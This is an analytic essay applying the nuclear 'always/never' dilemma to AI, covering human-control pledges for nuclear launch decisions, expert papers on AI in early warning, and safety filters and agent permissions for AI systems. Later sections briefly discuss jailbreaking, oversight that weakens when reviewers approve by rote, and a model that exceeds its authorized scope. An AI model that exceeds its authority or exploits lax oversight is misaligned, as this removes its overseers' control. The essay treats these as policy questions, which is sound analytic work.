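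In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on nuclear arms control and later on AI, described how the American rule began. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restrictions on its use in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, proposed that the government promise not to use AI for such decisions. He recalls Pentagon staff asking why anyone would do that, and thinks the promise got through partly because they had "bigger fish to fry".

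### Three official texts

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear strategy, commits the government to keeping a human in the loop, in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment does not mention AI, so it applies equally to older kinds of automation. "Informing" seems to cover the analysis of warning data, and "executing" the work of the crews who carry out the President's orders.

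Pranay Vaddi, the other guest in the interview and a former White House arms control official, said that Britain and France followed later that year. Britain made its commitment in June 2022, and the three countries submitted a joint commitment to a non-proliferation conference in July. The Pentagon did not publish its review until 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Vaddi's order of events is correct if the US review is dated to March, when the Pentagon sent Congress the classified version.

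The second text came out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru in November 2024. In the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account adds "instead of AI". Neither version specifies which human has control or mentions warning systems or launch crews. Vaddi would not call the text an agreement and described it only as evidence that both governments had the same intention.

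Congress produced the third text, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Its wording is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress named three things to protect:

- the functionality of weapons systems
- the validation of communications from command authorities
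- the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's decision.

The act became law on 23 December 2024, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024).

Vaddi reads "positive human actions" as requiring more than a presidential order. In his reading, if a president delegated some decisions to a regional commander, that commander would also have to take part. Vaddi thinks this requirement goes beyond the 2022 review, but the review already covered "executing" a decision. Section 1638 goes beyond the review mainly in the other two items on its list.

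The section's wording is also softer than some accounts suggest. Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty, but the advocacy group Encode, which helped draft the section, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. A 2023 bill would have been stricter. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a ban on spending government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system.

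### Which side of the dilemma the texts protect

All three texts concern who must decide or act, and none contains a promise that nobody will ever misuse a nuclear weapon. Requiring a human in the loop could not guarantee that. The rule blocks one route to a "never" failure, in which a machine starts a launch that no person ordered. It does not prevent a bomb from detonating accidentally in a burning aircraft, or stop a rogue officer, who could be the human in the loop.

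The rule could even weaken the always side, because an attack might kill the people whose participation the rule requires. The 2022 review does not mention this risk in its sentence on human control. It addresses the always side elsewhere, in its commitment to a "safe, secure, and effective" deterrent. "Effective" roughly corresponds to the always side, while "safe" and "secure" correspond to the never side. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and Missile Defense Review* (2022) calls maintaining such a deterrent a top priority.

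Among passages about AI, Section 1638 comes closest to protecting both sides of the dilemma. Validation serves both because a good system rejects forged orders and accepts genuine ones. "Functionality" could mean that a weapon works when the president orders its use, though Congress listed it under "safeguards" and may have been thinking only of safety. Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning and strategic communications, which would help a valid order get through.

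| | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide or act | The president, with a person in every critical step | A human, not further specified | The president decides and people carry out the decision |
| Always side | Outside the human-control sentence, as an "effective" deterrent | Absent | Partly, through functionality and validation |
| Never side | No critical step without a person | No decision by AI alone | Protection of nuclear safeguards |
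| Trade-off | Absent from the human-control sentence | Absent | Absent |
| Legal force | Executive policy | Non-binding | Statement of policy in an act of Congress |

The promises still appeared to be in place in 2026. Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson as saying the department still required a human in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. As Vaddi relayed it, that assurance covers the decision itself and is narrower than the 2022 wording about "informing" it. In June 2026 AI Frontiers still listed section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement among the limits on autonomous launch decisions. The same commentary argues that the two presidents agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered giving up the decision. If so, the statement required no concession from either of them and probably changed little. McGuire's story of puzzled Pentagon officials also suggests this.

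Russia has taken no clear official position, although the commander of its land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". According to Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Pakistan endorsed a 2024 summit document that called for human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not.

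Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control over such weapons. The United States removed a sentence on the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI, reportedly to win the support of countries that feared the sentence would make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. These critics have a point, because a rule about who should use nuclear weapons assumes that someone may use them.

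### What being "in the loop" requires

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, illustrates how little the rule might require. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), he imagines a command chain in which AI does everything from reading the satellite data to sending the national leader a confident recommendation. A human is technically in the loop because the leader makes the final decision, but the leader knows nothing about the attack except what the system has reported.

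Such a chain would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, but it would probably break the American promise of 2022 if the government regards processing warning data as an action "critical to informing" the president. Lin thinks it is unclear whether the human-in-the-loop requirement covers that processing.

The person in the loop also has to be willing to disagree with the machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that warning software produces one false alarm a year and a duty officer dismisses 99 out of 100. A false alarm then gets past the officer about once a century. If the officer comes to trust the software and dismisses only half, one gets through about every two years, even though a human is still in the loop.

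Trust in the software also affects how officers respond to real attacks. The sceptical officer might wrongly dismiss 5% of them and the trusting officer only 1%. Growing trust would then shift the balance from "never" toward "always" without anyone deciding that it should. Saltini is unusual in warning about both too much and too little trust in AI.

Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" because they at least make officials ask what the person is there to do, though he admits neither has a firm definition. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) conclude that a commitment to human control may offer no meaningful safeguard without working definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks. Governments haven't settled which actions the commitment covers, or whether a person who only supervises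 a system and can interrupt it counts as controlling it.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Of the four expert papers from 2025 considered here, only Lin's states both demands of the dilemma. He writes that the chain of command is supposed to get a properly authorized launch order to the forces and to prevent a launch without one. He paraphrases the dilemma without crediting Feaver, and his footnotes for both points cite the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. He does not say that the demands conflict.

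Lin's main example is a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and the data looked like a Soviet attack. He argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the attack as real. A realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack, so someone had to check outside the system to tell them apart.

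He also argues that the danger depends on the weapons a country owns. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to attack, which gives a government a reason to launch them on warning. In a country without such missiles, an error in the warning software would be less dangerous. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should scrap its silos, but his argument shows that a government can reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, the "never" side of the dilemma, by changing its forces without changing its software.

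In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries less about a machine that launches weapons than about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, which take in information from many other networks. An intelligence analyst might use a chatbot for a report on conventional forces, and a nuclear planner might later receive a conclusion from that report without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

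Shanahan quotes American doctrine that nuclear command must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. Most of those requirements belong to the always side, but his own standard is on the never side. He would accept outright prohibitions where necessary "to preclude any possibility that a nuclear weapon is launched in error", which is "never" in the literal sense that Sagan thought impossible. He does not ask whether such a prohibition might cause a country to miss a real attack.

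Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, mentions that AI could report missiles that are not there or miss real ones. She proposes a threshold that no AI failure should ever lead to catastrophe. This doesn't help an engineer set the sensitivity of a warning system, because reducing one error usually increases the other, and either could be catastrophic. Her practical advice is better. She recommends AI for narrow tasks, with backup systems and human oversight, so that the whole system still works if the AI fails.

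Su and colleagues give missed attacks the most weight, because they think the fear of missing one gives states a reason to automate further. In May 2025 India struck a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for people to consult one another, so Su and colleagues think Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. The incentive would be weaker if Pakistan were confident that its weapons and commanders could survive a first strike.

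They also report signs that China wants to react faster. The US government has cited China's new missile silos as evidence of a move toward launch on warning, and a retired Chinese missile officer wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. If this is right, Narang's picture of a country that can wait to retaliate is becoming outdated.

| Text | Use of the dilemma | Treatment of the two errors |
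|---|---|---|
| Saltini, February 2025 | Absent | Names both, then sets a threshold aimed mainly at escalation |
| Lin, June 2025 | Paraphrased, without credit | Concentrates on false alarms |
| Shanahan, September 2025 | Absent | Concentrates on bad information and launch in error |
| Su and colleagues, October 2025 | Absent | Names both, and treats fear of a missed attack as a cause of automation |

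False alarms and missed attacks are warning errors, which are only part of the always/never dilemma. A text can discuss both kinds of error without considering whether a valid order would reach the crews.

Some of the experts' proposals would create the always/never trade-off that they leave out. Su and colleagues suggest that a shutdown mechanism, like the "kill switch" that technology companies discussed in Seoul in 2024, could prevent unintended use of force. An enemy who learned to trigger it could disable the system in the first minutes of a war. Lin suggests that AI might control access to nuclear weapons by recognizing authorized people, for instance by their walk. A guard with an injured leg might be locked out during an emergency. Both devices resemble the permissive action link, and both could fail impotent, meaning that they could block legitimate use.

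### AI as a threat to the always side

The always side gets more attention in this literature when the AI is an adversary's. Lin, Shanahan, and Su and colleagues all warn that AI could help an adversary find missile submarines. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that recommends mobile land-based missiles as insurance against this.

McGuire and Vaddi disagreed in their interview about how soon submarines might become detectable. McGuire doubts that anyone will be able to hide a vessel hundreds of feet long, and would not count on hiding one even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think detection is close, but suggests that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its weapons. Horowitz and colleagues were sceptical in 2019 because underwater sensors have a short range. McGuire in effect replies that better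 software needs a much weaker signal.

None of them includes figures on how well today's systems can find a submarine, and governments would keep such figures secret. The argument still matters to the debate about human control because leaders who doubted that their submarines could stay hidden would have the motive for automation that Horowitz and colleagues described.

### Strategic Command's testimony

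General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Faster decisions favour the "always" side of the dilemma, while human authority over AI favours the "never" side. Cotton did not use the phrase "always/never" in the passage of his testimony that Shanahan quotes.

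His promise of faster decisions seems to conflict with Shanahan's judgment, six months later, that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The two are compatible if Strategic Command uses AI only in supporting work, such as sorting intelligence, where Shanahan expects errors to go unnoticed.

Cotton had acknowledged the problem in 2024. Saltini quotes his call for research into the cascading effects of AI models, their unexpected behaviour and their indirect influence on nuclear decisions.

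### How Vaddi uses the two demands

In this group of texts, Vaddi stated the dilemma's two demands most fully. He told ChinaTalk that nobody wants a nuclear weapon to go off without authorization, and added, "You always want it to work when you actually want it to work." He connected these demands with "positive controls and negative controls", terms Steinbruner used in 1986. Vaddi, too, paraphrased the dilemma, and he gave no source for it.

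Vaddi presented the demands as a cause of better weapons, saying they led to technical and design features that all nuclear-armed states now try to use. As examples of American progress, he mentioned warheads that are harder to detonate by accident and the retirement of liquid-fuelled missiles like the one that exploded in Arkansas. He did not mention a conflict between the demands. His account is close to the engineers' version of always/never, in which good design can serve both demands, and he had recently taken a post at Sandia. He was speaking for himself, however, and may have learned the idea during his years in government.

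The conversation shows one way the idea reaches people who work on AI. McGuire had told the host, Jordan Schneider, to read Schlosser's *Command and Control*. Schneider took from it a problem on the always side, which was how far down the ranks the authority to launch should go if an attack destroys Washington. Vaddi answered mainly with the never side, describing how the United States had made accidents less likely. Together they covered most of the dilemma, but neither used its name or mentioned Feaver.

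McGuire came closer than Vaddi to weighing one side against the other. He argued that the United States gives up little by keeping the president's decision in human hands, because it has backup arrangements for an attack on its leaders and is confident that its forces would obey an order. Removing the human, in his view, would add a large risk for a small gain. He thinks Russia has more reason to automate, since its leaders trust their people less. His explanation fits the story that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, but he offered no new evidence for it.

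This is a better argument for the rule than a general appeal to human judgment, because it can be checked against a country's circumstances. It also implies that the case for the rule is weakest where commanders are least reliable or most exposed. Lin claims that no one has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision, but Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode comes close. They argued for it on the grounds that American leaders were becoming more exposed.

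McGuire would apply the rule firmly only to the first use of nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to delegate decisions once a nuclear war has begun, and thinks AI might make some of them, possibly including decisions to use more weapons. Vaddi imagined a president approving a whole plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike their own targets. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system can do this now.

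The 2022 promise has no such exception. It applies "in all cases" and covers both starting and ending nuclear use. On McGuire's reading, the human could drop out of the loop just when leaders were trying to stop a limited nuclear war from spreading.

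## The phrase applied to AI systems themselves

In the debate over human control of nuclear weapons, AI is something that might set off a weapon or stop it from working. Other writers treat the AI system itself as the dangerous object, much as Sandia's engineers treated a bomb. If the always/never dilemma carries over, such a system should always do its work when a legitimate user asks, and never do harm for anyone else or on its own initiative.

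### A case study of Sandia's engineers

A case study of Robert Peurifoy and his allies at Sandia appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 June 2022, according to Nukewatch's *Case study* (2022). The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. The study describes "always/never" as a principle for nuclear weapons, and its author thinks the military cared much more about "always". The study draws no link to AI.

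The lessons of the nuclear case are about persuasion. Bill Stevens estimated that Sandia's engineers had briefed some 5,000 people by 1990, with little effect on the weapons already in service. In the spring of 1989, Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, and Peurifoy briefed him for thirty minutes. Glenn raised the matter with James Watkins, the energy secretary, who took it to Dick Cheney, the defense secretary. In June 1990, after a series of articles in the Washington Post, Cheney ordered the removal of the missiles that most worried the engineers from aircraft on alert.

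The author credits Peurifoy's persistence and allies such as Glenn, who had influence and little to fear from the Pentagon. The engineers might have won sooner if they had approached the right civilians. Gordon Moe, who led a critical review of the weapons program in 1988, had worked in the White House in the early 1970s and couldn't recall anyone raising the problem with him then. The author has fairly low confidence in these lessons because many records are still classified and most of the main participants are dead.

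Stan Spray, who ran Sandia's independent safety assessment group, thought designers listened to him because he reported to senior management rather than to the people in charge of the design. An AI company could likewise have its safety testers report to senior management.

The comparison works less well once the product is deployed. Sandia lost control of a bomb when the military took it over, which is why the argument about retrofits lasted sixteen years. A company that runs a model on its own servers is better placed than Peurifoy was, because it can change the model for every user overnight. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, it is worse placed than he was, because it can't recall them.

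### The nuclear precedents in AI research

AI governance researchers rarely draw on the control of warheads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Typical nuclear precedents |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret; the failed postwar plans for international control |
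| International security and strategy | Arms races, mutual assured destruction, limits on the spread of fissile material |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control treaties |
| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing, inspection and liability rules for nuclear power |

Weapon control comes up only in a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Ding, which refers to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complex devices required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because explaining them can expose sensitive information. AI developers can learn something from this about sharing such controls with a rival, but not about how often the controls would block authorized use.

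Some of this gap may come from the way Hatz searched. The search terms she lists include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but not "command and control" or "permissive action link". She also excluded works that make no recommendations for AI. She could therefore have missed a paper about warhead safety. Still, her results fit other commentary. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* points to norms, institutions and verification as the lessons of the nuclear age. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that officials compare superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field, with the Manhattan Project and the brief American nuclear monopoly.

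The work on domestic regulation comes closest to an engineering standard. One proposal in the review would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance, as modern nuclear safety regulators do. But this rule comes from nuclear power, where an operator who doubts a reactor's safety can shut it down and lose some electricity while other plants keep the grid running, whereas a state that shuts down its nuclear arsenal loses its deterrent. Researchers who borrow from nuclear power therefore adopt a strict "never" requirement but a fairly mild "always" requirement. Most AI products may indeed be more like reactors than warheads.

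Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and can show in advance which policies will fail. By that standard, always/never is worth borrowing if developers can learn from the ways it doesn't fit AI.

### The roundtable of February 2026

In February 2026 more than sixty specialists met in Washington to discuss what people who work on AI could learn from the nuclear age. The phrase "always/never" does not appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes the meeting and includes two background papers, by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Austin Long of MIT.

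Long discusses uses of AI that bear on both demands. On the always side, he thinks AI could help if, for example, a missile failed at launch. Software could quickly work out whether another missile could take over its target without leaving a second target uncovered. He puts this at the risky end of his scale because the software would be redesigning an attack in real time. On the never side, he expects the risk of a false alarm from AI in early warning to be modest compared with the risk from the present semi-automated system. Lin's example of the 1979 training tape is a reason to doubt this. Long weighs risk against benefit for each use of AI, but he doesn't present the two demands as a conflict that runs through the whole command system.

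Panda's paper is more relevant to AI as a hazard in itself. He writes that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, came from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives, and not fundamentally from the bomb. He therefore wants AI developers to think about their organizations as well as their models. He also recommends vetting people who operate powerful AI systems in sensitive settings, much as the American Personnel Reliability Program vets people who work with nuclear weapons. This is close to Feaver's view that people matter more than hardware, although Panda doesn't mention Feaver.

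The participants warned most consistently about speed. One panelist said that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and other human channels time to work. The always/never dilemma doesn't account for this benefit, since a system can satisfy both demands whether it gives leaders another hour to hold back or no time at all.

### Locks and automatic commitments

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on AI policy, cites Stein and Feaver's 1987 study of permissive action links (PALs) to support the idea that a state can credibly lock its own weapons. It proposes an "active shield", the engineer Eric Drexler's term for a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use in attack. If the United States built such weapons, its rivals could be surer that it would not use them for a first strike.

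A PAL stops people without authority from using a weapon, but the president can still have the weapon unlocked. An active shield has to stop the president too, because the rival fears a properly ordered attack. The "never" side of the dilemma then covers some valid orders, which Feaver's definition leaves out.

The shield must also determine on its own when to unlock, by checking data about the world for an arming condition such as an enemy attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that this logic has to resist deception by both the operator and its adversaries. An operator might fake signs of an attack so that the shield unlocks for a first strike. An adversary might hide signs of a real attack so that the shield stays locked, in which case it has failed impotent. A stricter arming condition makes the operator's deception harder but the adversary's easier, so the always/never trade-off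 remains, though the paper's discussion of the locks doesn't name it. The guarantee also depends on the owner not building a second set of weapons without the constraint.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the Soviet Perimeter system as a warning about AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. An agent that is certain to carry out a threat or promise may gain trust or an advantage. But the paper says Perimeter would have left little chance to override a launch once the system was triggered. Some Soviet testimony describes a less automatic system, though the point about commitments doesn't depend on which description is right.

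The recommended remedy is to add fail-safes and human oversight. But a commitment that someone can cancel is less convincing to the other side, a drawback the short case study doesn't discuss. Its second example, one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, also shows how weak an override can be, because the operators had one minute to stop the system and decided to trust it.

### Does a developer have an always side?

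An AI company that isn't sure a model is safe can leave it unreleased, whereas a nuclear state can't simply go without a working deterrent while its rivals keep theirs. The company loses sales and people miss out on the model's benefits, but no enemy gains the chance to destroy the country. On this view, AI has no serious "always" requirement, and a developer in doubt should choose "never" every time.

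One reply is that competition takes this choice away. Panda lists incentives to rush deployment and test less thoroughly among the obstacles to a safety culture, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy treats adoption as a race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

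This reply has some merit, because the "always" side of the nuclear dilemma also comes from rivals and would disappear if every state gave up its weapons together. But a company that releases a model three months late has a good chance of catching up, while a country that loses its arsenal to a surprise attack does not. Competition also explains why a company might accept more risk, but it doesn't show that the public should want it to. A president who keeps missiles ready can at least claim that doing so protects the people who bear the risk of an accident.

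Military use provides a stronger reply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, must meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems. Suppose a ship's crew relies on such a model to tell incoming missiles from harmless objects. If the model refuses to answer because the request mentions weapons, the crew may die. The "always" requirement is then as strong as in Feaver's account, although a ship is at stake rather than a country.

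The "always" side depends on what people use the system for. It hardly applies when a model writes advertisements, but it applies strongly when the same model helps to run a hospital or an air defence battery. The company that trained the model may not know which of these it is doing. Withdrawing a model is also harder than not releasing it, because by then customers may have dismissed the staff or scrapped the equipment that did the work before.

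Selling AI systems to the military raises the question of who decides the balance between "always" and "never." In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense had a dispute over the company's safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists cites it as a warning of what happens when industry and government are not aligned. A company can regard a safeguard as protection against misuse, while a commander sees a fault that could stop the system from working when needed. Congress could settle such arguments over PALs because the government owned the weapons, but the government does not own the AI models or the companies that build them.

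### Who gives a valid order?

An American launch crew has to refuse an illegal order, but otherwise it only has to confirm that the order came from the president. It doesn't have to judge whether the target is reasonable.

A popular AI system may take orders from millions of people, nearly all of whom are entitled to use it, so checking who they are does little to prevent misuse. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack, and both may have paid for an account. The system therefore has to judge what the request is for, usually from a few lines of text. A plausible false reason may mislead it, whereas a PAL requires the correct code regardless of why someone wants to use the weapon.

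AI systems are easier to misuse than nuclear weapons, which a thief must first obtain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a wider variety of people can misuse AI than can misuse fissile material, and people can "jailbreak" an AI system by wording requests so that it ignores its restrictions.

Even so, AI systems have something like a chain of command. A developer sets general rules, a business that builds a product on the model may add its own, and the user gives instructions within both. This resembles pre-delegation because the developer gives users permission in advance, under stated conditions, and is not there when they act. A request outside those conditions is unauthorized, even if it comes from a paying customer. The analogy therefore holds, but "authorized" here means "within the rules set by a private company".

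Developers can also go back to checking users' identity for the most dangerous uses. They could give verified laboratories help with pathogens while denying it to the public. The nuclear dilemma then returns, because someone can steal a laboratory's password, and a researcher who has forgotten it may lose a day's work during an outbreak.

Long gives an odd case in which the order comes from an AI. A leader who doesn't trust any successor might want a simulation of his own judgment to decide on nuclear retaliation after his death. Long accepts that the idea is both appealing and dangerous, and leaves open whether anyone could build a faithful simulation. If the simulation ordered an attack that the leader would have rejected, the crews could not tell. They could confirm that the order came from the authorized machine, but the machine's authority depends on its judging as the leader would have,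 which nobody could check after his death.

### An invented filter

A filter that screens requests to an AI system illustrates the trade-off, here with invented figures. Suppose the system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. One filter stops 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. A stricter filter stops 99.9% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

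| Arrangement (invented figures) | Harmful requests that get through each day | Legitimate requests blocked each day |
|---|---|---|
| Looser filter | 10 | About 100,000 |
| Stricter filter | 1 | About 500,000 |
| Looser filter, with a second check on blocked requests | About 20 | About 10,000 |

The stricter filter stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 44,000 for each harmful request stopped. Most people would accept that trade-off if the harmful request would help someone start an epidemic, but it would be a terrible one if the request would help with a petty fraud. About 99% or more of the requests that the filter blocks are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare.

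In the last row, a second check reviews everything the looser filter blocked. It releases 90% of the legitimate requests but also 1% of the harmful ones. Legitimate users are much better off, but ten more harmful requests get through each day. Adding a second channel of locks involves the same kind of tradeoff.

A company can block fewer legitimate requests by applying the stricter filter only where the danger is greatest. If 100,000 of the daily requests concern dangerous biology, a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests would stop about 5,000 a day instead of 500,000. The people wrongly blocked would be biologists, who may have the best reasons to ask.

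The percentages assume that each harmful request has the same independent chance of getting through. But someone who fails can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, compared with about 10% if the chance is 0.1%. Someone may also publish a wording that always works. If 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests use it, the looser filter lets through about 109 instead of 10, and the stricter filter still lets through about 101.

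Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in which failures people notice. Real launch orders have been almost nonexistent, so a lock that would jam in wartime may go undetected for decades, while an accidental explosion would be obvious to everyone. With the filter, wrongful blocks are easier to notice than harmful answers. Some of the 100,000 people wrongly blocked will complain or move to a competitor the same day, but the company may never learn what became of the ten harmful answers. Commercial feedback therefore pushes an AI company toward the always side, even if nobody there has decided that usefulness matters more than safety.

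### A standard for devices and a system that chooses its actions

Engineers could set the 1968 limits because a warhead either stays inert or detonates, and because they could rely on physical facts such as a melting point. An AI agent that can send messages, write programs and spend money has no comparably short list of outcomes. Participants at the 2026 roundtable called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They also described the models as so sensitive to context that a general certificate of safety would be hard to justify.

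Even the unit of measurement is uncertain, as it was before Walske's letter. At 10 million requests a day, a limit of one serious failure per million requests allows ten a day, while one per billion allows between three and four a year. But an agent may take thousands of steps to answer a single request, and a limit per request doesn't account for how much harm it can do along the way.

Averages are also less reassuring when all copies of a system are identical. A flaw in an AI model, like the W-47's faulty safety mechanism, is present in every copy, so a person who finds it can exploit it everywhere at once.

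The best reply is that Feaver never relied on a standard for devices. He was concerned with officers, who understand their orders, interpret them and sometimes disobey, and whom no one has certified to a one-in-a-billion standard. States restrain officers by choosing them carefully, training them, limiting what each can do alone and watching what they do. A company can treat an AI agent in much the same way. It can give the agent access to a customer's calendar but not bank account, or require a person to approve any payment. In Feaver's terms, this is assertive control. Letting the agent spend freely under written conditions is delegative control, which, as with nuclear weapons, is faster but provides less restraint.

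His paradox of control probably carries over as well. If an agent has to ask for approval a hundred times a day, the person reviewing its requests will start approving them without reading, and the restriction, though still in force, will no longer protect anyone.

Two differences between officers and AI agents limit the reply. An officer tempted to act without orders has colleagues who may refuse to cooperate. Copies of one model are not independent in this way, so using a second copy to check the first may add very little. An officer also has a career, a family and a fear of prison, while it is unclear what would similarly deter software. The political science version of always/never fits AI agents better than the engineers' version, but many of its remedies assume that the agent is human.

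The roundtable's advice to test the whole team of people and software, not only the model, follows the same logic. So does its warning against "function creep", in which a tool introduced for support work gradually takes on decisions that nobody has reviewed it for. An agent's authority can grow each time a busy employee clicks to grant it another permission, without the written order that usually changes an officer's authority.

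### Holding back a model that exceeds its authority

If a company finds in internal tests that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorized scope, and cancels the public release, it gives up use of the model in order to avoid unauthorized action. Filtering users' requests would not fix the problem, because the fault is in the model's own behavior.

Choosing "never" would be fairly easy here if customers already had an earlier model and nobody depended on the new one yet. The company might lose sales to competitors, but no one would lose a service. Withdrawing a model that a hospital or an army was already using would be much harder, just as Peurifoy found it easier to block new bombs than to get old ones off alert.

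Cancelling a public release would also leave the company with the model. If staff kept using it for research or programming, it could still exceed its authority, and it would have access to the company's own systems.
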